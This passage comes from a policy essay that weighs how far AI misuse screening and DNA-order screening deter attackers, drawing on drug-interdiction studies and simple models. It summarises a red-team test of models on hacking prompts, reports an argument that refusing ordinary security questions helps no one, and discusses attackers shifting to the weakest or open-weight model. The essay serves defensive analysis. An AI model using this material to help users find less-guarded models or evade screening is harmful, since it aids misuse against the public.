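A second set of prison interviews was much less encouraging. In *Measuring the Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Operations on Drug Smuggling, 1991-1999*, written for the White House drug policy office, Layne, Bruen and colleagues (2001) asked high-level cocaine smugglers about their attitude to risk. Of those who answered, 94% would have carried on with a 10% chance of arrest, and 63% with a 50% chance. Conviction worried them more, with 71% willing to carry on at a 10% chance and nobody at a 25% chance. Even so, the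 71% is higher than the 20% to 50% that Anthony's thresholds for prison imply at a 10% chance.

Layne and colleagues point out that their sample was entirely different from the earlier one, and only about a dozen people answered some of the questions. Many couldn't think about risk as a probability. They feared informers most. They had also expected a sentence of about ten years, when 25 years or more was realistic for people at their level, and none said they would have carried on if they had faced 25. This suggests that a severe penalty can fail to deter people who don't know about it. An AI developer that refers dangerous users to the police would probably deter more misuse by saying so prominently.

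*Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies* (Thompson, 2021) estimates similarly high thresholds for deterring smugglers at border checkpoints. Cells that smuggle drugs into the United States from Mexico tolerate losing up to three loads in ten, so deterrence might begin at about a 30% chance of detection. For people who smuggle radioactive material, the estimate is 40% to 70%, because one sale could earn them many years' income. Those figures rest on 56 incidents and a theory of decision-making that nobody has tested on smugglers.

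The same theory predicts that deterring someone from starting to smuggle is easier than making an established smuggler stop. If that also holds for AI misuse, screening would mostly reduce the number of newcomers and do less to stop criminals who already depend on AI for their income.

### Where the blocked traffic went

By 1999 Peruvian farmers had abandoned 66% of their illegal coca fields, but traffickers had planted enough in Colombia to keep total production about level. Anthony and colleagues stress that replacing the Peruvian supply took four years of hard work. In the meantime, American street prices rose by 40% for several months, and the share of US workers who tested positive for cocaine fell by about 15%. The delay therefore reduced some drug use, even though traffickers eventually replaced the supply.

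*Sealing the Borders* (Reuter, Crawford and Cave, 1988), a study from the US research organisation RAND, had predicted something like this. It simulated smugglers who could choose among eleven routes and moved as they learned which were risky. When the chance of interception rose from 20% to 50% on five routes, seizures rose by 58% but cocaine consumption fell by only 15%. Consumption fell by 25% when ten routes had the higher rate. Smuggling accounted for only about a tenth of cocaine's final price, so even a large rise in smuggling costs made little difference to users.

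Reuter and colleagues had to guess many of the model's parameters, and their results for marijuana were quite different. The higher rate on ten routes cut marijuana consumption by 60%, though the model left out American growers, who could have replaced some of the imports. The simulation is therefore more useful for its logic than for its percentages. *Simulation of Adaptive Response* (Caulkins, Crawford and Reuter, 1993), a later paper on the same model, warned that simple estimates of interdiction can be too optimistic if they ignore the smugglers' fallback of carrying small loads over land.

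Real operations often moved smugglers without making cocaine scarcer. Layne and colleagues examined 14 US operations near the border and along the sea and air routes to it. Six measurably changed smugglers' routes or methods, but only three raised cocaine prices. Frontier Shield, a Coast Guard operation in the eastern Caribbean, did neither, although Anthony and colleagues cite it as fitting their deterrence model. Operations closer to the source did better, and the Peruvian shoot-down policy was among those that raised US prices. This independently supports the claim that the policy worked, at least for a while.

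### Open-weight models as the fallback

Someone refused by one AI model can switch to another much more easily than a smuggler can find a new route. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models within reach. It also says the attacker may give up or attract attention before finding a model that breaks. On that view, strong safeguards at several companies still help, because each gives the attacker another chance to quit or be noticed. But an attacker who already knows which model is weakest has no reason to try the others first.

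Adversaries who use open-weight models mostly don't have to adapt to screening, since nobody monitors what people do with a downloaded copy. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and governments, compared models' responses to hacking prompts in September 2026. Six models received 1,849 single-message prompts written by people, and an automated judge counted an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst-scoring model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

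That is a large gap, but the 44% covers only one open-weight model, and the test didn't let anyone rephrase a refused request. A violation rate also doesn't measure how much an answer would help. A weak model that readily gives mediocre advice could have a higher violation rate than a strong one that occasionally gives excellent advice.

Oathout and colleagues conclude that a frontier model protects no one by refusing to explain an ordinary security tool, because developers lose help and attackers switch to a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for basic questions but weaker for tasks that only the best models can do, because the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. Rescorla puts the historical lag at six months to a year, though in some measurements from mid-2026, recent Chinese models compete with the leaders on some tasks.

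How much a screen achieves after displacement therefore depends on how many blocked people move and how good their next option is:

net reduction in harm = s × (1 − m × k)

Here s is the share of misuse that the screen stops, m is the share of blocked people who go elsewhere, and k is the share of the same harm they can do there. The numbers below are invented.

| Who is blocked | s | m | k | Net reduction |
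|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual scammers, most of whom give up | 90% | 20% | 90% | 74% |
| Organised hackers with a good open-weight model | 90% | 90% | 90% | 17% |
| A group whose only alternative is a much weaker model | 90% | 90% | 30% | 66% |

The hackers in the second row and the group in the third are equally persistent, but screening does far more against the group because its alternative is poor. For the hackers, raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would add less than two points to the net reduction, while making their alternative half as useful would add more than 36. When blocked users have a good alternative, a developer's decision to release a capable model for download, or to filter dangerous material out of it first, can matter more than how good any classifier is.

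This is also why a screen on a new model may be worth more than its long-run effect suggests. If unscreened models take nine months to catch up, k starts low and rises, and defenders have nine months to fix software or prepare vaccines, though the screen's value then depends on whether they do.

### Would screening by 80% of DNA companies be enough?

The strongest claim for partial screening concerns synthetic DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by Sentinel Bio staff for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that risk falls meaningfully once roughly 80% of providers screen both orders and customers. According to the essay, this works despite the gap left by the other 20%, because an attacker who can't tell which providers screen must either risk an investigation or give up.

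Its example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars were equipped.

The comparison with LoJack makes DNA screening look more effective than it is, because car thieves steal many cars. With transmitters in 2% of cars, a thief who steals 50 has about a 64% chance of taking at least one that police can track. With the same coverage, someone who needs only one successful DNA purchase would face that 2% risk once or a few times. LoJack shows that hidden, partial coverage can deter frequent offenders, but it is weaker evidence about someone planning a single attack.

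IFP also describes a model, made with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande, that follows an attacker who may be deterred, caught or free to try again. In it, coverage of 10% or 20% has almost no benefit, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. IFP calls 80% a target and says that nothing special happens at exactly 80%. Sentinel Bio provides the model on request but hasn't published it, so readers of the essay can't see how much of the result comes from the model's assumptions about deterrence and policing.

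A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter. Let c be the share of providers that screen, e the share of dangerous orders that a screening provider stops, and r the chance that a stopped order ends the whole attempt through arrest or discouragement. If the attacker chooses providers at random and otherwise keeps trying, then

chance of eventual success = (1 − ce) ÷ (1 − ce + ce × r)

The table sets e at 90%, which is optimistic.

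| Providers that screen | Success if a stopped order never ends the attempt | Success if it does half the time | Success if it does 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 58% |
| 80% | 100% | 44% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 11% |

Coverage of 80% reduces the danger a great deal if somebody follows up on the stopped orders. Without follow-up, even full coverage only delays a patient attacker. The last 20 percentage points of coverage are at least as valuable as any earlier 20, so 80% makes sense only as an interim target.

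The claim's most fragile assumption is that attackers don't know which providers screen. If an attacker can identify one that doesn't, every figure in the table except those in the last row becomes 100%. Thompson calculates that a drug organisation needs about 200 crossings to estimate a checkpoint's scanning rate to within five percentage points. Someone planning one biological attack couldn't safely place nearly that many test orders, so secrecy should last longer for DNA than it does at the border. IFP opposes public lists of companies that screen, but this secrecy conflicts with ordinary commerce because researchers who must buy from certified suppliers under the new US policy need some way to identify them.

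The assumption about effectiveness is further from true. If e is about 5%, as in the covert test by Edison and colleagues, even full coverage stops only one order in 20. IFP wants governments to extend coverage before they spend heavily on better detection, which is reasonable as long as the rules also require companies to act on what they detect.

Reaching 80% would be hard. By IFP's count, the United States has 25% of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, China has 33% and the European Union has 11%. Perfect compliance in all three would cover only 69%, so some companies elsewhere would have to screen voluntarily. The forthcoming US and EU rules would cover at most 36%. The count also excludes companies that make short DNA fragments or machines for printing DNA in the laboratory, and people trying to avoid screening could turn to either product next.

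A partial rule in one country can raise screening standards in another through trade. IFP reports that a German provider started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US research grants.

### Harm that accumulates and harm that takes one success

A screen that stops 90% of fraud should remove about 90% of the damage, unless fraudsters try more often, which they may well do. Thompson shows that a large drug organisation could absorb even a 50% detection rate by sending more loads, raising prices or accepting a little less profit. If AI lets a scammer make ten times as many attempts for almost nothing, a screen that blocks 90% of them leaves the number of victims unchanged. For this kind of harm, limiting volume and closing accounts quickly matter as much as the detection rate.

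If screening cuts each group's chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack by 90%, whether that is good enough depends on how many capable groups try. People often say it isn't, because one success is a catastrophe. In the invented example below, each group has a 20% chance of success without screening and a 2% chance with it.

| Capable groups that try | Chance of at least one attack without screening | Chance with screening |
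|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 64% |

An imperfect screen prevents most of the expected deaths when attempts are rare, just as it prevents most losses from fraud, but when there are many attempts it mostly delays the first disaster. Deterrence is especially valuable in that second case. If the threat of arrest deterred 25 of the 50 groups, the chance of an attack would fall from 64% to 40% with the same classifier.

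Deterrence and refusals remove the hesitant and impatient groups first, so those that remain may be the best equipped to use an open-weight model or to do without AI. A terrorist group also needs only one of its attempts to work, as Thompson notes, whereas a drug business needs most of its shipments to get through. A risk that would ruin a drug business might therefore not discourage a terrorist group.

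### What is known about the attempts developers blocked

Public evidence about real attempts comes mainly from the companies that stopped them. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon, and the company banned the accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The requests came from researchers, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmful biological work is often hard to tell from beneficial work. The cases are therefore better evidence that people ask AI for risky help than that any of them intended an attack.

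In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), David Stiefel treats the report as encouraging. He argues that it moves the debate beyond hypotheticals, since some people clearly do try to misuse AI, and that the risks remain manageable because companies and governments invest in safeguards and detection. The first point is sound, but the second doesn't follow from the report alone, because a company can describe only the misuse it noticed.

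Anthropic stopped at least two other groups late, as it did the rocket builders in Yemen. Anthropic says that a Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority before the company stopped it. In another case, criminals had already taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. The bans may have prevented further thefts, but they came too late to count as blocking either operation.

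Nobody has published what banned users did next, so the share who moved to another model is unknown. Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against hacking, are nearly absent from Anthropic's report. This may be a sign of displacement within a single company, with attackers avoiding the better-protected models. But attackers may also have tried those models and gotten nothing from them, had less access to them, or used them without being detected.

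Rescorla is much more pessimistic than Stiefel. In his July 2026 draft, he considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users, so he urges policymakers to concentrate on the damage further downstream. He is probably right that refusals alone wouldn't have stopped the Russian group, which had its own malware, staff with the skill to adapt, and a state backer that could presumably pay for computing. His argument applies less well to the many people with less skill or patience, and to misuse that needs a capability no open model yet has.

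Terrorist groups probably fall between those cases. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that they will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available software, and that AI's effect will be gradual. If so, they will be exposed to screening when they use hosted models, but they can fall back on open ones. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports poor results from a first trial of a benchmark that sends terrorist requests to closed and open-weight models.

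The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, looks beyond screening to the mistakes that could make such an attack possible. It considers choices by AI developers, model distributors and governments, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen. Including distributors makes sense because misuse can move to them. A developer that screens its own service perfectly still has no influence over a site that offers a similar model for download.
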